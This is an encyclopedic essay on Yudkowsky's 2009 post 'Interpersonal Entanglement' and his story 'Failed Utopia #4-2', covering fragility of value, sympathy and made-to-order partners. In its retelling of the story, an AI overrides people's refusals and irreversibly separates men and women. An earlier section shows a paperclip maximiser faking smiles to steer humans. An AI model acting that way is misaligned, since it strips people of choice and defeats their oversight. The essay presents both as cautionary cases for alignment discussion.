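# "Interpersonal Entanglement": Yudkowsky's argument against tailor-made companions

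## Fun Theory and the complexity of human values

In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, a January 2009 blog post, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that made-to-order romantic partners without consciousness would make human life poorer by making it simpler. He held that love ties two people's minds together through sympathy, so that each person's happiness comes to depend on the other's, and that this can't happen with a partner that has no mind.

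Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI. He published "Interpersonal Entanglement" on Overcoming Bias, a group blog he then shared with the economist Robin Hanson. LessWrong, a discussion site that opened soon afterwards and took over his archive, dates the post to 20 January 2009, the day before "Failed Utopia #4-2", his short story on the same theme. Both are among the twenty-six posts listed in LessWrong's *The Fun Theory Sequence*, which Yudkowsky wrote in a little over five weeks from mid-December 2008.

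Fun Theory was Yudkowsky's name for the study of what would make a very good future worth living in. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* lists questions that can sound unserious, such as how much fun the universe holds and whether we will ever run out of it, but he had a practical reason for asking them. George Orwell had complained that Christian writers could not describe a heaven where an ordinary person would want to be, and Yudkowsky thought that secular visions of the future had the same problem. He worried that if nobody could picture a future they would want, people might lose the will to work towards one, and an opponent of life extension could win the argument just by predicting endless boredom.

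In *31 Laws of Fun*, his summary of the Fun Theory series, Yudkowsky advises anyone designing a utopia to imagine an ordinary day in the life of someone already used to living there. An exhausted peasant would be delighted to hear that he never has to work again, but may be less delighted two months later. Yudkowsky also argues that a string of superb video games with no lasting consequences does not add up to a life story, and that people should plan their own futures rather than have a benevolent power choreograph them.

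The series also had a use in the design of AI. *Less Wrong/2009 Articles/Summaries*, written by pseudonymous volunteers, says that seeing how many things go into a life worth living also shows how much work it would take to build an AI that could play a good part in one. A machine told to maximise pleasure would leave out nearly all of those things.

### Complexity and fragility

Two theses support that idea, and they are often confused. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* states both. The first, complexity of value, is that no simple principle captures what humans care about. It holds that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A million ones in a row have a very short program ("print 1 a million times"), but the shortest program for a million coin flips is almost certainly not much shorter than the list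 of flips. According to the thesis, human values are more like the coin flips.

The main evidence that human values are complex is a list by the moral philosopher William Frankena of things that many people and cultures seem to want for their own sake, including life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, justice, freedom, novelty and a good reputation. Nobody has managed to show that these are all forms of a single value. Evolution may explain why. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, but it did so by giving them many separate drives, which persist even when they don't lead to reproduction, as when people enjoy sex with birth control.

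A utilitarian can accept all of this as psychology and still deny that it settles anything in ethics, because only some of the many things people want may matter morally. LessWrong concedes that this position is coherent.

The fragility of value is a stronger thesis than its complexity. It holds that a future that leaves out even a small part of what humans value may have almost no worth. The usual comparison is with a telephone number, which won't reach your friend if one of its ten digits is wrong. But an encyclopedia is also complex, and it is still good after losing one page in ten. Human values could therefore be complex without being fragile, so the fragility thesis needs its own argument.

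Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the idea that human values are complex is *Value is Fragile*, posted on 29 January 2009. He admits that the post gives the conclusion without most of the argument, which he estimates would take the reader back through three quarters of his posts on Overcoming Bias. He instead describes imagined minds that each lack a single human value.

One of these minds has almost every human value except boredom. It finds the best experience available to it and replays it forever. If the worth of each hour depends only on what happens in that hour, a mind gets the greatest total by repeating the best possible hour, no matter how rich its other values are, because any change would replace that hour with a worse one. For humans, the worth of an hour depends partly on the hours before it, so repeating the same hour forever would not give the greatest total.

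Another mind wants all the feelings that humans most enjoy, but does not care whether the feelings are about anything. It feels that it has found the perfect lover, made an important discovery or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky says such a mind has become "its own experience machine".

The phrase "experience machine" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) imagined a machine that could give a person any experience they liked while they floated in a tank with electrodes in their brain. Nozick asked whether we would plug in for life. He expected most of us to refuse, and took this as evidence that we care about doing certain things and being a certain sort of person, not only about how our lives feel from the inside.

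Nozick's subject can decide from outside the tank not to enter, but Yudkowsky's version has no such moment of choice. The mind in *Value is Fragile* has no wish for real lovers or real discoveries, so it has no reason to object and will never feel that anything is missing. Only we can judge that something has gone wrong. Yudkowsky sees this as the danger, since a mind that has lost a value has also lost any motive to get it back. A critic may reply that if nobody in that future minds the loss, it is unclear whom it is bad for. The example relies on the reader sharing Nozick's reaction and does not answer this objection.

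Yudkowsky says that losing certain single values would destroy nearly everything worthwhile, while losing others would not. *In Praise of Boredom*, published eleven days earlier, lists his candidates for the most critical values, with sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top, though he calls the exercise a fool's errand. He writes that losing any of these three would destroy most of the expected value of the future, and that we might be able to befriend an alien species that had evolved just these few.

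### How sympathy ties minds together

Yudkowsky explains why sympathy belongs on that list in *Sympathetic Minds*, which he posted the day before *Interpersonal Entanglement*. He begins with how people predict one another. A human brain is too complicated for anyone to work out from scratch in one lifetime, the way a mechanic works out a car. But each of us has a brain very similar to the other person's, so we can put our own into roughly the state we think theirs is in and use what it does as a forecast. Yudkowsky calls this empathy, by which he means a method of prediction that a good poker player has and that implies no kindness.

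Sympathy goes a step further. We smile when the other person smiles and wince when they wince. Because smiling feels good and wincing feels bad, their state rewards or punishes us, and we start to seek out whatever makes them smile.

Yudkowsky's explanation of why sympathy evolved starts with kin. A mother who feels some of her child's pain will help in many situations that no specific instinct could cover. Selection might instead have produced an abstract desire that relatives get what they want, but the brain would then have needed some definition of "wanting". Sympathy required a smaller evolutionary change because the machinery for imitating other minds already existed. The same machinery then proved useful with allies. Vampire bats maintain friendships through a specific habit, sharing blood with hungry neighbours, but a creature that is pleased when its friends are pleased will do them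 favours of every kind. Yudkowsky suspects that the most formidable human is often the one with the most friends. People can switch sympathy off, as they do towards enemies in war, but he thinks, though he isn't sure, that it is on by default among humans.

This account is plausible, but Yudkowsky offers little evidence for it and hedges it often. Its neuroscience has aged worst. He relied on mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, a 2022 review of a decade of research by the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur, found strong evidence that the brain areas containing these cells help people copy body movements, and some evidence that they help people tell observed actions apart, such as two types of grip. It did not find that these areas work out what other people intend. Even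 in 2009, a cell's response to a raised finger did not explain how a person shares a friend's grief. Still, the argument about love can survive without mirror neurons, because it needs people to feel some of what those close to them feel, and this is commonly observed, whichever neurons are responsible.

To show that minds need not work this way, Yudkowsky describes a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Suppose it is not yet strong enough to ignore humans. It does not need to imitate them with its own mind, because it can build a separate model of each person, as it would of the weather. It also feels nothing when they smile. To such an agent, a human being is a machine that gives out coins when some levers are pulled in the right order and fires a bullet when others are pulled. The agent might well learn to display a smile as a way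 of pulling one of those levers.

The paperclip maximiser could therefore predict people very well while caring what happened to them only insofar as it affected paperclips. When two people love each other, prediction comes with concern, because each models the other by partly becoming like them and is then pleased or hurt by what they find. Yudkowsky says that sympathy "tangles" minds together, and the title of the next day's post refers to this image. In *31 Laws of Fun*, he concludes more generally that anything that reduces people's need to deal with other people makes human existence less complex and is a step in the wrong direction.

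### Would boredom really disappear?

One objection to the claim that human values are fragile is that the frightening examples could never happen. Any capable agent has to divide its effort between using the best method it knows and looking for a better one. An agent that never looked would do badly, so boredom, or something very like it, should arise in every capable mind.

Yudkowsky replies in *In Praise of Boredom* that an efficient agent explores only while the expected gain exceeds what it gives up. Suppose that trying something new means giving up value *c*, and has a probability *p* of finding an improvement worth *g* on each of the *n* remaining occasions to use it. The attempt is worthwhile as long as *p* × *g* × *n* is greater than *c*. Early on, there are many improvements to find and a long time to enjoy them. As the good ideas run out, *p* and *g* shrink towards zero, and the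 agent settles into repeating the same thing. Humans, however, keep wanting a steady supply of new things to learn even when the old ones work perfectly well, and repainting the same video game level in a slightly different colour does not satisfy us.

The reply is right that in a changing world, old methods would become outdated and exploration would remain useful. But the agent would need only the search, which it could leave to a subsystem with no inner life. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who play one perfect game level forever while nonsentient machines look for a better one.

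In the first comment under the post, someone whom others in the thread call Robin (presumably Hanson) raised a more awkward doubt, asking whether this was the human concept of boredom or merely Yudkowsky's. Robin wrote that many people seem happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and want a new car mainly because it shows that they are winning. Another commenter suspected that most of these people's lives vary more from year to year than it appears from a distance, and that most of them couldn't bear a life anywhere near as repetitive as a video game. That seems likely, but there could still be a minority who would not mind.

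### Other people's values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took this last point much further in his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*. He begins by asking why a small error in a goal should be so disastrous. The best general answer he finds is roughly that two slightly different goals may recommend the same actions in all the familiar cases, but a very powerful agent searches far beyond those cases. There, whatever scores highest on one goal may score no better than chance on the other.

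Carlsmith applies that argument to people, since it is not specific to machines and sets no minimum difference between the two goals. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness, and negative utilitarians, who want to minimise suffering, agree about most ordinary choices. With unlimited power, however, the first would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or life in an experience machine. By the standard of *Value is Fragile*, these friends are in effect paperclip maximisers. Carried far enough, the reasoning implies that each of us should trust nobody else with the future, and not even ourselves after we have read a book or fallen in love. Carlsmith is clear that Yudkowsky does not believe this, but objects that Yudkowsky's premises point towards this conclusion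 and that something further is needed to block it.

One could argue that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls that a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended, and he seems to be right. One could also deny that any single agent will ever push its goals to extremes, in which case small differences between people would have only small effects.

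The most useful reply starts from an observation, which Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, that Yudkowsky's examples of slightly different values are rather unusual. Removing boredom entirely is a drastic change to a mind, much larger than the difference between two people who disagree about how much novelty a good life needs. If fragility means only that a few values are indispensable, most people meet that requirement, because they have all of those values to some degree. Carlsmith expects that a great many people, given that kind of power, would create a far better future than one full of paperclips.

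The narrower thesis still implies that the friends who would choose the machine are wrong, but not that every small error is fatal. It also makes it matter far more which values are considered indispensable. Yudkowsky's case for sympathy in these posts rests on his own sense of what a life without it would lack.

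## First case: partners without minds

Yudkowsky opens *Interpersonal Entanglement* with a joke by a chat room user named reedspacer, who said that life in a volcano lair with catgirls would probably be a vast improvement for most of humanity. A catgirl is a stock figure of Japanese animation, a young woman with a cat's ears and tail, but Yudkowsky uses the word for any romantic or sexual partner that is not sentient, whatever it looks like. He sets aside conscious beings created to staff the lair, because creating them raises other objections, and people who choose to grow a tail, which he considers little different from wearing lingerie.

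Yudkowsky turned the joke into a test he named Reedspacer's Lower Bound. Anyone proposing a utopia should check that it would be at least as much fun as the lair, and propose the lair instead if it wouldn't. He thinks a surprising number of utopias fail, including the Christian heaven. RomeoStevens, a commenter on Alicorn's *Local Ordinances of Fun* (2012), later suggested raising the minimum to whatever a person could arrange for himself with a holodeck, the room in *Star Trek* that simulates any place and any company.

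A friend once told Yudkowsky that he wanted to spend a million years having sex with catgirls after the Singularity, the point at which superhuman AI would transform human life. When Yudkowsky said that he would get bored, the friend replied that he would edit his brain to prevent it. Yudkowsky says he responded with a scream. One commenter fairly complained that a scream is not an argument, but the series does supply one, which is that a mind without boredom would replay its best hour forever.

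Two years later, the friend had changed his mind. Yudkowsky attributed the original wish to the appeal of a vivid fantasy and a failure to appreciate how long a million years is. The friend had been wrong about what he would enjoy, but Yudkowsky's main objection is meant to apply even to someone who would enjoy such a partner.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky does not number his steps, but they run roughly as follows.

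1. Brains are the most complicated things people deal with, so dealing with other people is among the most complex things they do.
2. Love is, at least potentially, the most complex way of dealing with another person. It has something in common with being kind to friends and family, negotiating with allies and outwitting enemies, and sympathy also ties each lover's feelings to the other's.
3. A partner without a mind has no feelings for anyone to become tied to, so sex and romance with it are a single-player game.
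4. If people could get the pleasure of romance from such partners, they would largely stop seeking it from one another.
5. Human life would then lose the most complex enjoyable thing in it and get something simpler in exchange.
6. Human life becomes worse when its peak complexity falls.

He concludes that replacing human lovers with mindless ones would be a major step in the wrong direction.

The argument depends most on its sixth step, the only one about what is good or bad. Yudkowsky supports this step by analogy. Life would also become simpler if people lost boredom, sympathy, or any concern for what is real outside their own heads, and he expects readers to recoil from all of these losses. He does not argue that complexity is good in itself, which would be hard to defend. A bitter divorce is usually more complicated than a contented marriage, and few people would think it better for that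 reason.

One commenter, who later withdrew the remark, denied that romance was especially complex. The commenter's own relationship included fights, but not about anything mysterious, and its joys did not end once the partners knew each other well. In 2013, when LessWrong readers worked through the old posts again, someone raised a similar doubt in the thread under *[SEQ RERUN] Interpersonal Entanglement*. This person saw no evidence that people in general want demanding relationships, noted that they tend to choose partners of their own background and class, and compared romance to hunting, which most of humanity has happily given up. Another reader answered that people can get the psychological rewards of hunting, such as feeling capable, in other ways, but that nothing yet seems to replace a relationship with another sentient being. This is a good answer, but it doesn't depend on romance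 being complex.

On a more charitable reading, if people value many different things, a change that makes life much simpler has probably removed one of them, and we should find out which. Here it would be the tie to another mind. This version of the argument could hold even if love isn't the most complicated thing people do, but it assumes that sympathy with a real person is worth having for its own sake. Yudkowsky mostly relies on his readers to agree with him about that, as Nozick did with the experience machine.

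### The statistical sex problem

Yudkowsky thinks human romance is flawed. On his account, natural selection left men and women with partly conflicting interests. A woman must invest nine months in a child and usually far more, while a man may invest only a few minutes. Only the woman can always be certain that the child is hers. The sexes still needed each other to reproduce, so evolution made them attracted to each other, but it did not make either sex into what the other would most like. So even if each person has an ideal partner somewhere, ignoring competition for that partner, Yudkowsky says that the species as a whole has "a statistical sex problem".

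Yudkowsky's example is how often people want sex. He says a histogram for men wouldn't match one for women. The evidence supports him. Baumeister, Catanese and Vohs, in *Is There a Gender Difference in Strength of Sex Drive?*, reported that men want intercourse more often and show many other signs of stronger desire. Frankenbach, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Sex Drive*, combined 211 studies of more than 620,000 people and found that men's sex drive was stronger on average by 0.69 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people within a group vary (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.81).

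Men may overstate their sex drive, and women may understate theirs. *Huge study finds men have a stronger sex drive than women* (Hedrih, 2023) describes how Frankenbach and colleagues checked for this. Sex between a man and a woman counts once for each of them, so heterosexual men and women should report the same averages. They did report having sex equally often, but the men reported more partners and more one-night stands, which should be impossible in a representative sample. After adjusting for biased answers, the researchers still found a gap of 0.54 in sex drive.

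If men's and women's sex drives follow normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width, with centres *d* standard deviations apart, the area the curves share is 2Φ(−*d*/2). Here Φ(*x*) is the fraction of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. With a gap of 0.69, the overlap is about 73%, and roughly one woman in four has a stronger drive than the average man. Halving the gap would raise the overlap to about 86%. If the gap started at the adjusted figure of 0.54, halving it would raise the overlap from 79% to 89%.

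How much this would help actual couples depends on how they pair up. If they paired at random, partners would differ in drive by about 1.26 standard deviations on average, and halving the gap between the sexes would reduce that only to about 1.16, because most of the mismatch would come from ordinary differences between individuals. But if the man with the strongest drive paired with the woman with the strongest drive, the second strongest with the second strongest, and so on, every couple would differ by 0.69, and halving the gap would halve every couple's mismatch. Real couples presumably fall somewhere in between. They may also start closer together than the 0.69 figure suggests. In *Associations of Intimacy, Partner Responsiveness, and Attachment-Related Emotional Needs With Sexual Desire*, an analysis of about 7,000 people that allowed for age and length of relationship, gender accounted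 for only about 2% of the variation in desire. A gap of 0.69 between two groups of equal size would account for about 11%.

The cause of the gap is disputed. *Age Effects on Women's and Men's Dyadic and Solitary Sexual Desire* presents both an evolutionary explanation much like Yudkowsky's and a social learning explanation, in which people reward women less than men, or punish them more, for expressing desire. *Can Sociocultural and Contextual Factors Explain Gender Differences in Sex Drive?* (2024), a reply to Frankenbach and colleagues, offers a blunter explanation, that women get worse sex than men do. *Sex Differences in Sexual Motivation in Humans and Other Mammals* also considers this explanation viable. If it is correct, much of the problem lies in how people behave in bed, and solving it would not require editing anyone's desires.

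Yudkowsky's other factual claim is weaker. He bet that gay and lesbian couples are happier on average than heterosexual ones, and said a quick search seemed to confirm it, but he named no study. Psychologists have more often found that the two groups are about equally satisfied. Even a clear difference would not show that men and women are badly matched. As one commenter noted, same-sex couples have no standard script and may design relationships that suit them better. Social pressure also pushes people into heterosexual couples and out of homosexual ones, so the same-sex couples who stay together may be unusually keen to do so. Sexual frequency gives his theory some indirect support, although it does not measure happiness. Peplau (2003) suggested that frequency in heterosexual couples may be a compromise between the partners' wishes, and noted that lesbians report having sex less often than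 gay men or heterosexuals.

### Splitting up or changing a little

Yudkowsky fears that men and women would respond to the mismatch by giving up on each other and retreating to mindless partners of the opposite sex, designed to please them. He imagines them becoming two new species that never meet, with the men on the east side of the galaxy and the women on the west. He finds this "kind of sad" and sees it as running away from the problem.

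He would prefer to make a few small psychological changes to both sexes, in behaviour, desire or both. He is willing to bet that these could remove 90% of the needless frustration in relationships for large parts of the population, while still leaving people to love someone who was not tailored to them. *31 Laws of Fun* generalises this advice. Life in a good future should not always be easy, but it should not be pointlessly and unresolvably frustrating, so a designer should nudge the two distributions until people can solve the problem themselves.

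In the comments, Yudkowsky imagines a parliament in which delegates for men and women bargain over the changes. Both sides agree that men should become better at reading women's minds. Because this mostly gives women what they want, the men ask in return to close the gap in sex drive more by raising women's desire than by lowering men's. One reader asked what would happen to people who refused, but nobody in the thread answered. The reader said that these people would either benefit from everyone else's changes without contributing, or somebody would have to force them to change.

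Another reader pointed out that a "nudge" is a modification of the brain under a nicer name, and accused Yudkowsky of allowing such changes only for ends he approved of. Ghatanathoah, a later commenter, replied that learning a language also changes the brain, and that the nudges seemed closer to learning than to a lobotomy, but admitted to not knowing what the acceptable changes had in common. Whether a change is acceptable depends partly on its size. The friend who wanted to delete boredom would have lost an entire value, whereas someone whose desire for sex rose or fell a little would keep all their values. But even a small change can be wrong if somebody else imposes it.

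In the next entry of *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky himself warns that tampering with minds is far more fraught than tampering with environments, and advises trying the environment first. Alicorn saw a contradiction and took three minutes to list alternatives, including perfect birth control and protection from disease, more energy and free time, complete privacy, and better information about how to be good in bed. If bad sex explains much of the gap in desire, that information might do more than any nudge.

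Yudkowsky ends the post by saying that he would like humanity to stay together, at least for as far ahead as he can see, but he admits that he can't bring himself to argue that this wish should bind anyone who doesn't share it. His argument gives people who value human love a reason not to trade it away, and it gives the designer of a utopia a reason not to make the trade too tempting, but he does not offer it as grounds for a ban. Someone can think a future without human love would be worse and still deny that anyone has the right to prevent it.

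### Chess computers and volcano lairs

A commenter called Steppenwolf disputed the idea that a mindless partner must be a simple one. If you had got all the philosophy right, knew exactly what a flourishing life would be for you, and designed a catgirl to match, she might not be easy at all. A chess computer isn't sentient, but it really does play to win, and the world's best player might rightly find its games more interesting than any human opponent's.

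Steppenwolf then argued more generally that human minds occupy a tiny corner of the space of possible minds, so the partner who would do most for your life is probably not human. There might even be ways of behaving that seem more human to us than the way people behave. Anyone who insists on human partners could therefore be giving up a staggering amount of both pleasure and quality of life. Steppenwolf allowed that a real human partner might be worth even that sacrifice, and asked only that Yudkowsky not understate how large it might be.

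Yudkowsky replied with a dilemma. If you sympathise with the catgirl, who has no feelings, you have either deceived yourself into caring about a person who does not exist or changed what you value, so that you no longer mind whether anyone is there. If you don't sympathise with her, you lose both the kind of sympathy that people have now and the deeper kinds that they might have later, such as the telepathic bonds between lovers in the fiction of Mercedes Lackey and Greg Egan. He said that in a holodeck, knowing that the people around you are not real has to change either your feelings or your values. He fears the simplicity of a world in which nobody but you is real.

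This reply in effect concedes Steppenwolf's point about complexity. Yudkowsky would object to the ideal catgirl however intricate her behavior, because she isn't anybody. The dilemma also leaves out the possibility of feeling sympathy for someone unreal while keeping one's values intact. People cry over characters in novels without believing that the characters exist or ceasing to care whether their friends are real. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that readers put the book down and go back to people who can love them. A life in which every loved one was fictional would be much closer to what he describes.

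Chess gives some support to both sides. Computers have played better than any human for decades, yet people still play one another and follow human championships, which suggests that they want more from an opponent than good moves. Many of them also play against computers. One commenter, pnrjulius, similarly said that someone who plays only the computer misses the chance to play with friends. MikkW answered that chess against an AI is "pretty compelling".

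### Is romance special, and must it be replaced?

Yudkowsky asked whether any part of human life was as complicated as romance. A commenter, Dave5, answered that parenting and politics both were, and that neither makes much sense with mindless substitutes. If that is true, losing romance would not lower the peak complexity of human life, and Yudkowsky's argument fails as first stated. No reply appears in the thread. The more general version in *31 Laws of Fun* avoids this problem because it does not rank romance above people's other dealings with one another.

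The prediction that people would abandon each other is easier to dispute. The commenter nazgulnarsil expected artificial partners to make human relationships healthier, since people could satisfy some of their urges in an afternoon on the holodeck and then go home. Yudkowsky's argument is much weaker against artificial partners that people use occasionally than against ones that replace human partners. He replied only to the suggestion that he wanted to keep people a little hungry so that they would appreciate their food, saying that a little hunger was fine but the present mismatch was far more than that.

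Mike Blume argued that the supplements had already arrived. He placed pornography, pop stars and boy bands on the same scale as catgirls, along with Kaylee, a character in the television series *Firefly* who is beautiful, has a strong sex drive and falls for a shy intellectual. He said technology will move people gradually along this scale, and asked at what point those who want a good future should resist. Ghatanathoah suggested looking at how people judge such things now. They tend to think it sad when someone has only pornography or romance novels and no human partner, but not when someone in a good relationship uses a little pornography. On that view, the danger depends on whether the substitute crowds out human love, not on how realistic it is.

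A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that an option can harm even people who rarely use it. *31 Laws of Fun* warns that an easy way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even for people who always refuse it. A couple having a difficult year might try less hard if each knew that a perfect partner was waiting in the next room. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how people behave, and the post offers no evidence for it.

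Another commenter asked whether a mindless lover or involuntary celibacy was better for people who can't find a partner. pnrjulius thought both were bad and celibacy perhaps worse. Yudkowsky did not reply, and his argument barely applies to these people, because they have no human romance for a catgirl to replace. He could argue only that a catgirl might stop them looking for one.

### Fun that does not suit everyone

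Alicorn complained more broadly that Yudkowsky's laws describe what he would enjoy and assume that other people are much the same. One law says that the future should hold pleasant surprises, but Alicorn hates surprises, and her entire comment on that law was a scream. She also disliked how often the laws recommend denying people access to something, because somebody will want it and will know that another person chose to withhold it. She could accept a very good future that was frightening, but one that was disappointing seemed terribly sad to her.

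When a reader told Alicorn that she was unusual, AdeleneDawner replied that people who are unusual in some way are not rare, and that every law might make some group of people scream. Vladimir_Nesov defended the series by saying that Yudkowsky wrote it to help readers notice flaws in proposed utopias, not as a list of rules for an AI to enforce. This addresses the charge that Yudkowsky planned to impose his tastes on everybody, but not the question of what should happen when tastes conflict.

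Pavitra pointed out that even if different people lived under different rules, some further rule would have to determine who got which. Catgirls would be a hard case for that rule, because each person's choice affects the others. Every man who leaves for a mindless partner is one fewer possible partner for women who want a human one, and women who leave have the same effect on men. A ban would disappoint people who want catgirls, but free choice might leave some people who want human love without a partner. Yudkowsky accepts that risk by refusing to bind people who don't share his wish. His nudges would reduce it only if they made human partners attractive enough that few people wanted to leave.

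## Second case: conscious partners made to order

In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, Yudkowsky set aside conscious made-to-order partners without saying what was wrong with creating them. A commenter called Kaj thought most people would want that kind of partner, and that even those who didn't would want one that seemed conscious. Kaj argued that the easiest way to build one that seemed conscious was probably to make it conscious, appealing to Yudkowsky's own arguments against philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave just as we do but experience nothing.

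Kaj expected these companions to be humanlike, with lives of their own, and to join society. Kaj thought a minority of people might want devoted slaves and go off by themselves, but the species would not split. Another commenter replied that mindless partners might arrive first, and companies could then shape people's tastes until they truly preferred mindless partners. Kaj's engineering claim is also weaker than it looks, because the zombie arguments concern a being that matches a person in every respect, and a partner who has to please only one customer might not need to match a person so closely. But if Kaj is even partly right, many of the partners people ordered would be conscious, and Yudkowsky would need a different objection to them.

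### "Failed Utopia #4-2"

The story Yudkowsky published the next day is about such partners. Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell on Mars, younger than he was, with a lost fingertip restored and his wedding ring gone. He finds an impossibly beautiful woman, who is weeping, and a withered figure that turns out to be an AI. Its programmer wanted people to be happy and believed that this wish included all the others. He gave the AI 107 precautions, including that it should never want to lie, arrange people's lives for them or tamper with their minds. It then became enormously powerful over about three hours.

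The AI has concluded that men and women can make each other somewhat happy, but not as happy as they could be. Each sex is too different from what the other wants, and the AI could close the gap only by altering minds, which it will not do. It has therefore moved all the men to Mars and all the women to a separate, distant place, and created "complements" for both. The men's are called verthandi. It has also ended ageing and lethal violence, and it expects humanity to be considerably happier in about a week.

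Stephen protests that he doesn't want this. The AI agrees that people would have programmed it differently if they had known what it would do, but it was not programmed to care about that, and its list of prohibitions doesn't include overriding his refusal. He asks it to die. About 89.8% of humanity has made the same request, and one of the precautions shuts the AI down when that share reaches 90%. Moments later it is gone, but everything it did remains. Stephen walks outside, whispers his wife's name and vomits on the new grass.

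The day before, Yudkowsky had proposed dealing with the same mismatch by slightly changing both sexes' minds. His fictional AI is forbidden to tamper with minds, so it replaces the partners instead. A rule that sounds like respect for people leads it to separate them. One commenter, AdeleneDawner, thought that the AI had changed people's desires wholesale anyway, by means of the new partners.

The woman in the cell insists that she is conscious and made of flesh and blood, although she is five minutes old. Yudkowsky confirmed in the comments that a verthandi is sentient, and asked readers to feel for someone dropped into that scene with no name and roughly generic memories. If Stephen comes to love her, he will be sympathising with somebody real, and their romance will be as multiplayer as any other. The argument against catgirls therefore doesn't apply to her. But she is still tailored to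 suit men, and the AI made her without asking Stephen, his wife Helen or the verthandi herself whether they wanted this arrangement.

### Which part is wrong?

Yudkowsky meant the world as a failure, but many readers liked it. One struggled to find reasons not to prefer it to the present, and another thought it was better than almost every utopia they had read about. Yudkowsky wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it, and whether the same readers would have attacked this one if he had called it a success. He also wondered whether women would be as content with the mirror-image story, about Helen and her "boreana", his name for the partners made for women.

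Yudkowsky then conceded that he would probably press a button that swapped our world for this one, because people are dying now and the swap would leave more time to build a better AI. A commenter suggested the word "mehtopia" for a future that is much better than ours but much worse than it could be, and he liked it.

This exchange is weak evidence about made-to-order partners, because the AI also abolished old age. Someone who would accept almost anything to stop people dying can favour the swap and still think the partners are a terrible idea. A fair test would offer readers the same long, healthy lives with and without the separation.

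The story also combines several possible wrongs, one of which is that the AI breaks up marriages. A commenter argued that if Stephen and Helen really love each other, each should be consoled to learn that the other will be happier. This uses Yudkowsky's account of sympathy against his story, but as the commenter allowed, a person can want someone's happiness and still grieve at losing them. Most people who love someone also want to share that person's life. Alicorn pointed out that the losses extend far beyond couples. Her father might well be alive in a few decades, and she could not see why having a boreana would make her stop missing him.

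Another factor is coercion. To remove it, one reader imagined a slightly better AI that added both kinds of new partner to an otherwise unchanged Earth, and thought everyone would gain. In that version, nobody would lose a spouse or a father by force, though people might still drift apart.

Z. M. Davis found that drift the most horrifying part of the original, because by the time the men and women had rebuilt enough technology to reach each other, they would be too happy to want to. The commenter nazgulnarsil doubted this, expecting that people would still want to visit even if they preferred their new homes. Four years later, in a reply addressed to a younger self, someone who appears to be Davis called the world a large improvement in the economists' Kaldor-Hicks sense, meaning that the winners gain enough to be able to compensate the losers. That standard doesn't require them to do so,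 and Stephen gets nothing he would accept in exchange for Helen.

The remaining objection is to the tailoring itself. TuviaDulin said that knowing a verthandi had been designed for them would spoil everything, because they would be unable to see her as a real person, however strong-willed she was. SteveJordan replied by asking exactly how much arguing and neglect would make her real enough. A third reader suggested designing the match so that each partner was the best one for the other.

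In a later thread, a commenter, Jiro, proposed two variants to separate these objections. In the first, the AI creates nobody but works out that everyone would be happier with a different human partner, reassigns them all, and puts the old partners out of reach. In the second, it breaks up every couple and directly stimulates everyone's pleasure (wireheading). The first variant is more revealing because it seems nearly as bad as the story, although nobody in it is made to order. This suggests that much of the horror comes from the forced separation.

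Jiro thought the artificial partners resembled wireheading, since people might not want either beforehand and yet be content afterwards. Nornagest answered that this argument applies to far too many cases. Small boys who think girls are disgusting usually change their minds, and nobody regards that as a catastrophe. Stephen's later contentment would therefore not prove that the AI had corrupted him. But it would not excuse the AI either, because the AI knew when it overrode him that he had made promises he wanted to keep.

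SamLL made a different complaint in 2013: the story seemed to assume that there are exactly two genders, that everyone is heterosexual, and that people have no use for the other sex except romance. SamLL wrote that even a five-year-old would ask about friends who are girls. Another reader replied that the AI does not speak for the author, and that the plot covers perhaps ten minutes in the life of one man in shock, so bringing in colleagues and hockey teammates would weaken it. This is a reasonable defence of a short story, which Yudkowsky said he wrote in one night. But the AI tells Stephen that he has also lost his daughter, Lisa, and he never mentions her. SamLL's complaint also exposes a gap in the AI's reasoning, since the AI considers only how well men and women suit each other as couples.

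### Creating someone who wants to serve

Suppose a man orders a conscious partner who will love him, and she does. Nobody is coerced and no marriage is broken. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended something close to this. When he first took up the question in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), the few philosophers who had discussed it agreed that robot servants as intelligent as we are would be slaves. Petersen argued that it could be permissible to design them to want the work.

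In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen (2011) imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that makes people to order, and argues in small steps about which of its buttons we may press.

1. One button makes an ordinary baby from a couple's DNA. This seems no worse than fertility treatment.
2. The next makes a robot with a mind like ours. If only the material differs, it is hard to see why this would be wrong.
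3. Another makes a person who dislikes tobacco or adores mathematics. Evolution might one day produce people like that, and they would be no less free than we are. An exact duplicate from the machine should be equally free.
4. Another makes someone whose greatest pleasure is making other people happy.
5. The last makes someone devoted to particular people. Petersen borrows an example from the philosopher Mark Walker, a robot nanny whose highest goal is to look after your own two children.

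A partner designed to love one customer falls into the same category as the nanny. Petersen answers the objection that she has no choice by arguing that nobody chooses their basic desires. Hunger is built into us, yet Gandhi could decide to fast, and a designed person could likewise reflect on her desires and refuse to act on them. He also thinks people confuse design with brainwashing, which overrides existing desires, whereas a designed person had no earlier desires to override.

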